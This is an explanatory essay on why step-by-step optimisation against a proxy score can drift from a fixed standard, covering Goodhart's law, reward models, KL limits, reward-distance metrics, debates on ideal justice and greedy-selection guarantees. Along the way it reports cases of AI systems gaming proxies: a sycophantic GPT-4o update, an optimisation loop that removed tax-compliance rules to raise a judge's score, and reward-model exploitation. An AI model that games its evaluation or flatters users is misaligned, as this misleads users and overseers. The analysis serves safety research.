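# Step-by-step improvement and drift from a fixed standard: when local optimisation stays aligned with a global goal

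## Why improving at every step does not keep a process near its target

Step-by-step improvement, also called local optimisation or hill climbing, means making a small change, scoring the result, keeping the change if the score has not dropped, and repeating. Developers train machine-learning models in roughly this way, and organisations do something similar when they adjust their work each quarter to raise a metric. The method is popular because it requires only a way to score each new result, so people can use it without knowing what the best result looks like.

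The score is rarely the thing people care about. Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* lists familiar stand-ins: test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare, and citation counts for good research. A process that never takes a step that lowers its score can still drift away from its purpose, and an example with two coordinates is enough to show why.

### Two properties that sound alike

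The *state* x is a list of numbers that describes the process at a given moment. The *evaluation* V assigns a score to each state, and the process uses that score to accept or reject its own steps. The *reference* r is the fixed standard by which people judge the process. It can be a set of acceptable states or a *true utility* function that measures the value the process is meant to serve, but here it is a single desired state. The *deviation* ‖x − r‖ is the distance from the state to the reference.

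*Step improvement* means that no step lowers the evaluation. For a process that moves continuously, this is dV/dt ≥ 0 at all times.

*Bounded deviation* means that the distance between the process and its target never exceeds a limit B fixed in advance, so ‖x − r‖ ≤ B however many steps the process takes.

V appears only in the definition of step improvement, and r appears only in the definition of bounded deviation, so connecting the two properties requires a further fact about how V relates to r.

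Suppose a process moves in a plane, starting at (0, 3), with the reference point at r = (3, 3). The evaluation is the first coordinate, V = x₁, and each step adds 1 to it.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Deviation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Each step improves the evaluation by 1. The process reaches its target at step 3, then moves past it, and by step 10 it is more than twice as far from the target as when it began. A larger tolerance only delays the point at which the process exceeds it. With B = 100, that happens at step 104. This is *drift*, deviation that accumulates over many steps, each of which may look acceptable.

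In each of the first three steps, V rose by as much as deviation fell, so a test of this evaluation on those steps would have found no flaw. The fourth step scores as well as the third, so the process's own record does not show that this pattern had ended.

Bounded deviation does not imply step improvement either. Suppose the state alternates between (3, 3) and (4, 3). The deviation never exceeds 1, yet every second step lowers V from 4 to 3. If we replace V with a perfect evaluation, the negative of the deviation, the other half of the steps worsen instead. A household thermostat works similarly. The room repeatedly overshoots the setting and cools, but it stays within a degree, which is close enough.

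### What does keep a process within a limit

The shape of the evaluation can connect the two properties. Stanford's *Basic Lyapunov theory* (2009), a set of lecture notes on control engineering, proves a boundedness theorem about an energy-like quantity that never rises along any path. If we reverse the sign, the quantity becomes an evaluation V that never falls, and the theorem becomes that every path is bounded if, for every level a, the states scoring at least a form a bounded set. This is true because a process that never lowers V always stays in the set of states that score at least as well as its starting point, and that set is bounded.

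In the example, the states scoring at least as well as the start are all those with x₁ ≥ 0. They fill half the plane, so the theorem puts no limit on the deviation. Suppose instead that the evaluation had a peak slightly away from r, such as V = −‖x − c‖² with c = (4, 3). A process starting from (0, 3) could then never leave the disc of radius 4 around c. The point of that disc farthest from r is (8, 3), so the deviation could not exceed 5, even though the evaluation is wrong. The bound depends on the starting point, though, and a start at (−100, 3) would allow a deviation of 105. The theorem guarantees some limit for each path, which is weaker than guaranteeing a limit chosen beforehand.

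Another result in the same notes, again with the sign reversed, is that if the evaluation V strictly rises at every state above some level, and the process starts above that level, then its path is unbounded. If the path stayed in a bounded region, V would rise at no less than some positive rate and eventually pass every value. This is impossible, because a continuous function on a closed and bounded region has a maximum. The walk to the right is an example. An evaluation that can always be improved is therefore a reason to expect the process to drift from its target.

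The more direct way is to forget V and constrain the motion. Let ẋ be the velocity of the state. The squared deviation changes at the rate 2(x − r)·ẋ, and this dot product is positive when the velocity has a component pointing away from r, negative when it has one pointing towards r, and zero when the motion is purely sideways. That gives a sufficient condition for a bound:

(x − r)·ẋ ≤ 0 whenever ‖x − r‖ ≥ B.

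A process that starts within B and meets this condition stays within B. To exceed B, its deviation would have to rise from exactly B to a larger value while staying at or above B throughout. This cannot happen, because under the condition the squared deviation does not increase when the deviation is at or above B.

The condition lets the process move in any direction inside the limit, including straight outward. At the limit or beyond it, the process may move inward, move sideways or stand still. In the example, the state reaches the limit at (3 + B, 3) with velocity (1, 0), and the dot product there is B, which is positive, so the condition fails. If a process always moves in the direction in which V rises fastest, the condition requires that V not increase in the outward direction at distance B or beyond. Closer to the reference, V can be badly wrong without breaking the bound. Checking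 the condition requires knowing r, or at least which direction is outward, and the score alone doesn't provide that information.

Ghorbal and Sogokon (2020), in *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets*, credit the mathematician Nagumo with the first exact criterion of this type, in 1942. A continuous process that starts in a closed set stays there if and only if, at every point of the boundary, the velocity points into the set or along its edge. For a disc around r, that means checking only the states at distance exactly B. The criterion assumes that each state has a single possible future, and it can fail otherwise. Suppose the deviation d grows at speed √(d − B) outside the limit. At d = B the speed is zero, so the boundary test passes, yet the process can still leave the disc along d = B + t²/4, which obeys the same rule. The longer condition, which also covers the states beyond the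 limit, excludes this case.

Most processes of practical interest move in discrete steps, which need a stricter rule than continuous motion does. A step Δ changes the squared deviation by 2(x − r)·Δ + ‖Δ‖². The last term is positive for any nonzero step, so even a step at right angles to the line from r increases the deviation. A process that starts at distance 1 from r and takes such steps, each of length 1, moves to distance √2, then √3, and reaches distance 3 after eight steps. If no step is longer than h, the process will stay within distance B of r as long as no step that starts at distance B − h or more increases the deviation. Steps that start closer to r are too short to cross the limit.

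### Policies, rewards and reward models

Much of the evidence about drift comes from *reinforcement learning*, which trains a system by scoring the actions it tries. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is what it writes next. A *reward* is a numerical score for an action in a situation.

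Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, set this out in the standard form, a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probabilities of what follows each action, a distribution of starting situations, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The return of one run is R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ and so on, where Rₜ is the reward at time t. The score of a policy is its expected return, the average over all the runs it might produce. (This literature uses "state" for the situation. In the sense used above, the state x that moves during training is the policy itself, V is its expected return, and each update is a step.)

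To improve a chatbot, OpenAI gives the model a prompt, asks for several responses, rates them, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

People cannot rate every response. In training from human feedback, developers collect a limited number of human judgements, typically choices between two responses, and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. They then train the policy against the reward model's scores. A reward model is a *proxy*, a measurable evaluation used in place of the true utility. It shares a weakness with the walk to the right. As Karwowski and colleagues note, it can be accurate on the kind of output it was trained on and still mislead, because optimising against it changes the kind of output the policy produces.

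The usual measure of distance between policies is the *KL divergence*. For two distributions P and Q over the same outputs, it is the sum over outputs of P(a)·log(P(a)/Q(a)). It is zero when the two are equal, and it is not symmetric. With P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.9, 0.1), the divergence of P from Q is about 0.51 and that of Q from P is about 0.37, using natural logarithms. Developers often penalise a policy for its divergence from the *starting policy*, the model as it was before optimisation began. Papers tend to call this the "reference policy", which is easy to confuse with the true reference. A model with zero divergence from its starting policy deviates from the true reference by as much as the starting policy did.

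Keeping each update small does not guarantee that a process stays near its target. *MMLA* (2026), which describes a learning architecture with a memory, proves a bound on how far a chain of small updates can move a policy. Distance here is the largest difference in probability that two policies assign to any event, which ranges from 0 to 1. If each update has a KL divergence of at most κ from the policy before it, then K updates move the policy at most K·√(κ/2) in a given situation. With κ = 0.02, each update adds 0.1 to the bound, so after ten updates it reaches 1, the largest possible distance, and no longer limits the drift. The policy may move less than this because updates may partly cancel, but the bound does not guarantee it. *MMLA* also notes that for any two different policies, the new one is worse than the old under some bounded utility, so the small size of a change is no evidence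 that the change is good.

### Where the gap comes from

A process can pass all its own checks and still drift from a fixed standard if its evaluation differs from that standard, if the evaluation changes along the way or compares only neighbouring states, or if the rule for choosing steps is based only on the next step. These causes can occur together, but they call for different repairs.

The best known of them is the difference between evaluation and reference, which is known as *Goodhart's law*. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote about the Bank of England's difficulties with monetary targets in "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. According to a Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography, this was the first reference to what became the law. In the wording that Karwowski and colleagues quote, any pattern observed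 in data "will tend to collapse" once people try to use it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

The popular version is also too strong. Neth points out that a proxy and the true utility can sometimes reach their maximum together, and then no amount of pressure on the proxy does harm. Goodhart's "tend" is the safer reading. Karwowski and colleagues expect true utility to rise with the proxy until their correlation breaks down, and then to fall. The stretch beyond this turning point is *overoptimisation*. Their example is a student whose exam results reflect knowledge of the subject until the incentive to do well grows strong enough to make cheating worthwhile. The two-coordinate process has this shape if true utility is taken to mean closeness to r. One common reason the correlation breaks down is that the proxy omits things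 that compete with it for limited resources.

An imperfect measure does far more damage inside an optimisation loop than in a single measurement. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a case from a system that automatically rewrote an AI agent's instructions and used a language model to judge the results. The agent was correctly flagging documents for missing tax clauses, but an inverted label in the data made those flags look like false alarms. To correct this apparent fault, the loop removed the tax-compliance rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the score but made the agent worse at its job. In a one-off test, the same bug would have produced one wrong number. A single incident in one team's system is little evidence of how often such things happen, but the mechanism is general, since a loop that optimises a biased score keeps moving in the direction of the bias.

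The result can be even worse when the evaluation changes between steps. For example, suppose a process starts at the reference, (3, 3), and the evaluation is the first coordinate on odd steps and the second on even steps. The process moves by (+1, −2) on odd steps and (−2, +1) on even steps, so each step raises the current evaluation by 1. After ten steps, it is at (−2, −2), about 7.1 from the reference, and scores lower on both evaluations even though every step was an improvement on the one used at the time. The same failure can occur when an evaluator compares each candidate only with its immediate predecessor. Its verdicts may not match any single score, in which case a long run of wins need not amount to progress.

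Something close to this happened to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had a written standard for how its models should behave, the Model Spec, which explicitly discourages this. The update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which "had looked beneficial individually". One of them changed the evaluation itself by adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's account, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

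Before launch, the model did well in offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update on the basis of the test results and user feedback. It began to roll the update back three days later. OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and writes that the individual changes "may have played a part", so it is uncertain how much the new reward signal contributed. But the combined update was clearly unacceptable, even though its parts had been approved separately.

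A step rule that looks only one step ahead can stop at a *local optimum*, a state that no single permitted step improves, even though a better state exists further away. It can also accept losses that it doesn't detect. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example, in which programs replace themselves with updated versions and an automatic gate accepts an update only if it raises a test score. The test counts a task as solved only if the program finishes it within a time limit, while the true score counts every task the program would eventually solve.

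Suppose a program solves all ten of its test tasks, but too slowly for the time limit, so its test score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task and breaks its solution to another that was still too slow to count. The test score therefore rises by one and the true score falls by one. After five updates, both scores are 5. Every update met the gate's standard, and nobody was trying to cheat.

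Moser and colleagues built this chain by hand, and it proves that such a decline is possible, not that it is common. The timed test can fairly be called another proxy, and the case another instance of Goodhart's law, but the repair is different. The test already measures the right thing on the right tasks, so a longer time limit is enough to expose the loss, whereas extra time would not have helped the evaluation that measured only x₁. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the limit short for routine updates and occasionally re-testing with a longer one. They leave open how fast the hidden loss can grow when the proposed updates adapt to the re-testing schedule.

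## Choosing the reference, the measure of deviation and the tolerance

The walk to the right had a known target, and its deviation was the ordinary distance from that target. For most real standards, someone has to decide what the reference is, how to measure deviation from it and how much deviation to allow. These choices can determine whether a process looks steady or badly adrift.

### Forms of reference

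A single ideal state r, with deviation ‖x − r‖, suits quantities that have a right value, such as room temperature or a drug dose. Measuring the deviation still requires a judgement about how to put the coordinates on a common scale. If one coordinate is a dose in milligrams and another is a temperature in degrees, the formula treats an error of one milligram as equal to an error of one degree.

When several states would do equally well, the reference is a set, and the deviation is the distance from x to the nearest member. Suppose that every state with a first coordinate from 2 to 5 is acceptable in the walk to the right. The deviation is zero from step 2 to step 5 and reaches 5 at step 10, compared with 7 for the single target. Replacing a set with its midpoint can fail because the midpoint may not belong to the set. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are both acceptable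 rules, but driving down the middle is not.

If the reference is a true utility function u, the deviation at x is the highest attainable utility minus u(x). Neth points out that decision theorists normally treat au + b, for any positive a, as representing the same values as u. Subtracting cancels b but not a, so a deviation of 5 can't be interpreted without knowing the scale. Dividing the deviation by the gap between the best and worst attainable utility removes a and gives a number between 0 and 1.

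Distance from the ideal state and lost utility can rank the same two states in opposite orders. In an example of Neth's, a state consists of an amount x of happiness and an amount y of beauty, true utility is x + y, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with neither amount negative. The best state is about (3.32, 3.32), with utility 6.64. A state of about (4.25, 0) is further from this ideal than (1.5, 1.5) is, at 3.45 against 2.58, yet it loses only 36% of the attainable utility, compared with 55%. A rule that kept the process within distance 3 of the ideal would therefore reject the better state and accept the worse one.

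Language model developers usually have no ideal policy to measure from and no formula for true utility, so they measure KL divergence from the starting policy. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) say the purpose is to keep the model close to the kind of output the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's errors should be small. That aim is sensible, but KL divergence measures how much the model has changed, and people usually want to know how much harm the change does.

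### Small divergence, large loss

Suppose the probability of one output rises from 0.001 to 0.01, while all the other outputs become slightly less likely in proportion. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old is

0.01·log(0.01/0.001) + 0.99·log(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the output costs 10,000, perhaps because it is a command that deletes a customer's records, the expected loss rises from 10 to 100. If it costs ten million, the expected loss rises from 10,000 to 100,000, and the divergence is still 0.014, because no cost appears in the formula.

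The opposite mismatch also occurs. Kwa and colleagues searched for strings of text to which an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave unusually high scores. They considered a policy that behaves like the 2023 model Llama 2-chat 99% of the time and produces the best of these strings the other 1%. Its divergence from Llama 2-chat is 13.35 nats, about 950 times the figure above, because the original model would almost never write such a string. The average reward rises by only about 0.026.

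Whether a limit on divergence also limits the average of some quantity depends on how rare its extreme values are. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution, and any positive limit on KL divergence, another distribution within the limit has a mean as high as one likes. The proof gives outcomes beyond some large value t a total probability of about c/t. This raises the mean by about c, however large t is, while the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. For light-tailed distributions a limit on divergence does limit the mean. (The difference matters for KL penalties in training, which can fail when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed.)

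### The angle between an evaluation and the true utility

When the reference is a utility function, evaluators can also measure how far the evaluation is from it before the process starts. The size of the difference between the two reward functions is a poor measure of this distance. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that multiplying a reward by a large constant can change it greatly without changing which policies it favours, while a tiny reward and its negative differ only slightly but favour opposite policies.

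Suppose a chatbot can give one of three responses to a single question.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Distance from true reward | Projected angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0° |
| Proxy A | 10 | 12 | 20 | 21.1 | 0° |
| Proxy B | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5.7 | 98° |

Proxy A is twice the true reward plus 10, so it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. Proxy B is much closer to the true reward by plain distance, but it scores the wrong response higher.

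The *projected angle* in the last column is computed in two steps. The first, projection, subtracts each row's mean to remove any constant added to all three rewards. A policy's score is the average of the three rewards, weighted by the probabilities of the responses, so such a constant changes every policy's score equally and cannot affect a comparison. After projection, the true reward becomes (−2, −1, 3), proxy A becomes (−4, −2, 6) and proxy B becomes (−2, 3, −1). The second step finds the angle between two of these vectors, whose cosine is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Dividing by the lengths removes differences in scale, such as the doubling in proxy A.

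When there are many situations, Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving later actions less weight. The expected return is the dot product of these frequencies with the rewards. The projection removes every part of the reward that doesn't affect how policies compare. The simplest such part is a constant. Another is *potential shaping*, a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from situation s to situation s′, where Φ assigns a number to each situation. Over a run the bonuses cancel in pairs, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting situation. Two rewards can also divide the credit for an action differently among its possible outcomes without affecting the comparison, provided the expected credit is the same. Skalse and colleagues build on a proof that two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only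 in these ways and by positive scaling.

An angle of zero therefore guarantees that the evaluation and the true utility rank every pair of policies the same way. Every step that raises one raises the other, and the same policies are best for both. The guarantee holds only in the environment used for the calculation, because the projection depends on what each action leads to. An angle of zero also does not ensure that training will find the best policy.

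For an angle θ above zero and up to 90°, the loss of true utility is bounded. Let v be the total change in the policy's action frequencies over the whole process. If no step lowers the evaluation, v points at most 90° away from the projected proxy. In the worst case, v is at right angles to the proxy and leans away from the true reward, and true utility falls by ‖v‖·‖R₀‖·sin θ, where R₀ is the projected true reward. The possible frequencies form a bounded set, so v has a maximum length however many steps the process takes. An extra fact of this kind can connect step improvement with bounded deviation, though the bound may be far higher than anyone would tolerate. Karwowski and colleagues use the same geometry to decide when to stop.

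The projected angle belongs to a family of measures that Skalse and colleagues call STARC metrics, short for standardised reward comparison. Suppose a second reward ranks a new policy at least as high as an old one, and measure the loss from switching to the new policy as a share of the first reward's range. For any metric d in the family, they prove that this loss is at most U·d, and that it is at least L·d for some such pair of policies, where U and L are positive constants. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) proves a bound for another distance, but only for policies that are already optimal for one reward or the other, so it is less useful halfway through training. The proofs in *STARC* cover every pair of policies, but they assume finite numbers of situations and actions.

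In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC metric correlated at 0.856 with the loss from optimising the wrong reward, compared with 0.778 for EPIC, an earlier measure. Estimating the distance is harder in larger environments. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous motion, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a version that differed only by potential shaping. The real distance was 0, but the estimate was about 0.9. The negative of the true reward, which is at distance 2 by definition, was estimated at about 1.7. The estimates ranked the proxies correctly, but a tolerance of 0.5 would have excluded the shaped reward, even though it is a perfect proxy.

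### Does the standard have to be an ideal?

Choosing a measure still leaves open whether to measure from the best possible state. Political philosophers have debated this question about justice. John Rawls held that a theory of the perfectly just society should serve as a benchmark for existing societies and a long-term target for reform.

Amartya Sen argued, in a 2006 paper and in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), that people choose between available options and can compare two of them without knowing the best one. We can tell which of two mountains is higher without knowing anything about Everest. Estlund, in *Just and Juster* (2016), grants that ranking alternatives from less to more just would be enough for choosing among them, without any line between just and unjust.

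Sen's argument works well when a change in one direction is always an improvement. If less oppression is always better, we can compare two societies by how oppressive they are, without referring to an oppression-free society. The argument works less well for a room whose target temperature is 20 degrees, because both warmer and colder are worse and nobody can rank two temperatures without knowing the target. An ordering also provides no tolerance. To declare that a process has gone too far, someone has to draw a line, which Estlund's practical chooser doesn't need. *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) rejects the claim that theories of perfect justice are redundant, but agrees with Sen that theorists should turn more of their attention to making things better.

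In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), A. John Simmons defended the long-term target. The easiest improvements may lead to a society that is only somewhat more just, and away from the ideal, so he judged a reform by whether it leads towards the ideal. Critics answer that a society that resembles the ideal more closely is not necessarily better. A perfectly just society might need no scheme to compensate victims of injustice, but abolishing such a scheme today would make an unjust society worse. Simmons has a good answer, because the steps towards the ideal need not resemble it. But applying his test then requires knowing a great deal about which steps lead there.

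Gerald Gaus pressed that difficulty in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). Institutions interact, so the landscape is rugged, with many local optima, and people can judge only arrangements fairly close to their own. They must therefore choose between "relatively certain (perhaps large) local improvements in justice" and a distant ideal that they may never reach and may have misidentified. The *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) explains that Gaus thought a diverse society could see more of the landscape than a uniform one, but its members would disagree about what to look for. Some followers of Rawls deny that people have to choose, because fixing nearby injustices often teaches them what fuller justice would require. Wiens (2017) objects to the landscape metaphor itself, because it can lead political philosophers to overlook what it leaves out. Similarly,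 a thermostat is a useful model of how disease rates and vaccination rates affect each other, but someone who took it to define public health would overlook budgets and local culture.

*Pursuing social progress* (Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate how much the choice matters. Each possible society is a square on a 33 × 33 grid, similar societies are neighbours, and each square has a value. Local improvers move to the best of the eight neighbouring squares and stop when none is better than their own. Ideal-seekers know where the best square is and move to the most valuable of the three neighbours closest to it. The simulation covers 5,000 landscapes with between 1 and 19 peaks, and each landscape has 250 agents of each type placed at random.

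All the ideal-seekers reached the ideal, and 35% of the local improvers did. On average, the improvers stopped at about 73% of the ideal's value. More peaks made them less likely to reach the ideal but raised their average final value. With one peak, 54% reached it and the average final value was 59%, while with nine or more the figures were about 29% and 78%. But about 17% of the ideal-seekers' steps lowered their value, and they spent 12% of their journey below their starting value. Averaged over the whole path, the two groups did almost equally well.

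In the first experiment, the ideal-seekers have exactly the knowledge that Gaus denied anyone has, and they face no obstacles. When Hankins and colleagues added obstacles, the ideal-seekers still reached the ideal more often than the improvers did, but a substantial share failed. These results come from random grids and cannot settle what a real society should do, but they show how much depends on the measure of deviation. A limit on lost value would have flagged an ideal-seeker crossing a valley, while a limit on distance from the ideal would have flagged an improver that settled on the wrong hill. A distant ideal is worth using as the reference if people have good reason to trust it and can bear the losses on the way to it. Otherwise true utility, or the best available ordering, is the safer standard.

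### Telling revision from drift

Some theorists respond to doubts about the ideal by treating it as provisional and adjusting it as they learn. This seems reasonable, but the standard can then shift along with the process it is used to judge. Hankins and colleagues warn that pursuing a series of intermediate ideals can lead away from the overall ideal. So we need a way to distinguish reasoned changes to the standard from drift in it.

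The natural criterion that an earlier standard must endorse a later one is too weak if it is applied only to consecutive standards. Suppose a hospital's rules allow an error rate of 1% and let managers raise the limit by a tenth of its current value each year. If they do so every year, the limit is nearly 11% after 25 years. The rules in force at the time permitted each increase, but the original rules would not have allowed the whole increase at once.

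Requiring a new standard to be justified under the *original* one blocks this route but creates a different problem. If the original standard is a utility function u, the policy that is best for u scores at least as high on u as the policy that is best for any replacement, so replacing u can never improve results as measured by u. A replacement can still be justified under u if it is easier to apply or guides people better when they lack information, but u gives no basis for correcting a mistake in its own values. Similarly, a constitution that permits slavery may contain no grounds for abolishing it. Agents that can alter their own utility function face a version of the same problem. Requiring justification under the *new* standard doesn't help either, because by the same argument the policy that is best for any standard scores at least as high on that standard as any alternative.

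Rawls's account of moral reasoning suggests a better test. He revised principles in light of judgements about cases, and vice versa, while holding a few judgements fixed, such as that slavery is unjust. People who run a process can similarly write down cases and verdicts before it starts. A revised standard that reverses one of those verdicts fails the test unless someone can explain what was wrong with the verdict. This leaves room to learn, but the standard can still drift in areas the cases do not cover.

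The reason for a revision also matters. If a factory exceeds its emissions limit and the regulator raises the limit for that reason, the change reflects no new knowledge about emissions. A new study of toxicity would be a proper reason, and it could just as easily lead the regulator to tighten the limit. Auditors can check for this difference, because revisions that follow evidence should sometimes increase the measured deviation. A long series of revisions that always reduces it is suspicious, even if each one came with an argument. Keeping the original reference and reporting deviation from both versions prevents a change of standard from hiding a change in the process. In OpenAI's sycophancy case, the written standard stayed the same, so the update was a departure from the standard rather than a revision of it.

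### Setting the tolerance

A tolerance should start as the largest loss that the people responsible will accept, in the units of the reference, and then be converted into a limit on something evaluators can measure. For example, the output that causes a loss of 10,000 has a starting probability of 0.001, so its expected loss is 10. If the people responsible will accept an expected loss of 20, its probability must stay at or below 0.002.

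They could try to enforce this with a limit on KL divergence from the starting policy. Raising the probability to 0.002 takes a divergence of at least 0.00039 nats, so a limit just below that would keep the probability under 0.002. But it would also forbid most useful training, because changes to harmless outputs count toward the same limit. Measuring the dangerous output directly is better, but it takes many samples. One occurrence in 1,000 samples is consistent, at the 95% level, with a probability as high as 0.0047. With 20,000 samples, 29 occurrences or fewer would put the 95% upper bound just under 0.002, and an unchanged model would pass this test about 98% of the time.

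If the measure is an estimated distance between rewards, the Reacher result suggests calibrating it first on pairs of rewards whose true distance is known. For the angle, Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating an upper bound from the learning method and the amount of training data, or from expert judgements of the true reward. It is safer to set this bound too high than too low. Too high a bound makes their stopping rule end training early and give up some improvement, but too low a bound voids the guarantee, and in the worst case the result is as bad as with no safeguard.

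The people responsible should write all of this down before the first step, while nobody has a result to defend. The record should include the exact version of the reference, the formula for deviation (including the direction, if it is a KL divergence), the inputs evaluators will compute it on, and the limit. It should state whether the limit applies at every step or only at the end, since a process that has to get worse before it gets better will break a limit that applies at every step. If the process moves in jumps, the record should set the point of intervention at least one full jump inside the limit. For the example above, an adequate entry might read: "Expected loss from record deletion, at the costs listed on 1 March, stays at or below 20 at every checkpoint. We test 20,000 samples from the fixed prompt set. At 30 or more deletions we stop training and restore the last checkpoint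 that passed. Only the data-protection officer may change this limit, and we will report results against both the old limit and the new one."

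## Testing whether local improvement leads to the best overall result

Suppose the evaluation V equals the true utility. If deviation means lost utility, a process that never lowers its score never increases its deviation, so it cannot drift. But it can still get stuck far below the best result, or take far too long to reach it. Both problems depend on the shape of V and the steps the process can take, which people can often check before it starts.

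### Scores with a single peak

The simplest safe case is a concave function on a convex set. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A function V is concave if, between any two points x and y, its graph never dips below the straight line joining its values there. In symbols,

V((1 − t)x + ty) ≥ (1 − t)V(x) + tV(y) for every t from 0 to 1.

Every local maximum is then a global maximum. To see why, suppose that no point near x scores higher than x, but some distant point y does. A small step from x towards y stays in the set because the set is convex, and by the inequality the new point's score exceeds V(x) by at least t(V(y) − V(x)). This amount is positive for every t > 0, however small, so some points near x score higher than x, which contradicts the assumption.

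The argument needs the set to be convex as well as the function to be concave. V = x is concave, but if x can only lie between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, a process that takes small steps upward stops at 1.

The process must also be able to move in every direction. Suppose two parts have to fit together, their sizes x and y are each between 0 and 10, and the score is V = x + y − 3|x − y|. V is concave, with a maximum of 20 at (10, 10). At (0, 0), enlarging either part by 1 lowers the score by 2, while enlarging both by 1 raises it by 2. A process that changes one part at a time therefore never leaves (0, 0). This cannot happen if V is also smooth and the range of each part's size doesn't depend on the other's size, because the slope in any direction is then a weighted sum of the slopes along the coordinates.

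Even with a single peak and free movement, a process can fail to reach the peak because its steps are too small. Let V = −|x − 2|, which peaks at 2, and let a process start at 0 and move right by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. Every step improves the score, yet the process never gets past 1. Each step has to gain enough, and a record that shows only that the score rose is not enough to check this.

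Without concavity, even reaching a local optimum can take impractically long. In *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) studied policies that make T decisions in a row, with two options each time. They prove that for some scoring rules, any method that changes one decision per update needs a number of updates at least proportional to 2ᵀ, even when the exact score of every neighbouring policy is known. For T = 30, 2ᵀ is more than a billion. This is a worst-case result, and their construction does not apply when the score just counts wrong decisions, because each correction then improves the score by itself.

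### Choosing items one at a time

Some problems have no slope to follow because the process builds a collection of separate items. A *greedy* method adds whichever item looks best at each step and never removes one. To make 6 from as few coins of 1, 3 and 4 as possible, it takes the largest coin that fits each time, which gives 4, 1 and 1. Two coins of 3 would have been enough. The method counts coins correctly, but taking the 4 leaves 2, which can only be made with two 1s.

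Greedy choice finds the highest total value when the permitted collections form a *matroid*. This means that any part of a permitted collection is also permitted, and that if one permitted collection has more items than another, some item from the larger one can be added to the smaller one to make another permitted collection. For example, committees with at most two members from each department form a matroid. If each candidate has a value of zero or more, and a committee's value is the sum of its members' values, the greedy method finds the best committee by repeatedly adding the most valuable candidate who still fits.

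To prove this, let g₁, g₂ and so on be the greedy choices, and let o₁, o₂ and so on be the members of the best collection, both listed from most to least valuable. Suppose k is the first position where oₖ is worth more than gₖ. The k items o₁ to oₖ outnumber the k − 1 items g₁ to gₖ₋₁, so at least one of them could have joined those k − 1. That item is worth at least as much as oₖ, so the greedy method would have taken it instead of gₖ. Therefore no such position exists, and the same argument shows that the greedy list is not shorter than the best collection.

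A budget can break the exchange condition. Suppose an organisation has 10 to spend. Project A costs 6 and is worth 7, while projects B and C each cost 5 and are worth 5. The greedy method picks A, which leaves too little for B or C, although B and C together are worth 10. The collection {B, C} is larger than {A}, but neither B nor C can be added to {A} within the budget. Whenever the exchange condition fails in this way, the greedy method will miss the best total for some values of the items.

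In many problems the items overlap, so their values do not add up. A second clinic in the same town helps fewer new patients than the first. A function is *submodular* if adding an item to a collection never raises the total by more than adding it to a smaller collection contained in the first. It is *monotone* if adding an item never lowers the total. Suppose a function has both properties, the empty collection is worth zero, and the only rule is a limit of k items. In *An Analysis of Approximations for Maximizing Submodular Set Functions* (1978), Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved that the greedy method then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

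The proof bounds the gap between the greedy collection's value and the best value, OPT. Suppose the greedy collection is currently worth v. Adding all k items of the best collection would bring its value to at least OPT. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each of those items on its own sum to at least OPT − v, so at least one item gains (OPT − v)/k or more, and the greedy choice gains at least as much. Each step therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, so after k steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ·OPT, which is below OPT/e.

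For k = 2, the guarantee is 75%, and the greedy result can come close to that minimum. Suppose an eastern clinic would serve 100 households, a western clinic would serve another 100, and a central clinic would serve 51 from each group. The greedy method picks the central clinic, which serves 102 households, and then adds one of the others, which serves 49 more. The total is 151, or 75.5% of the 200 that the eastern and western clinics would serve together.

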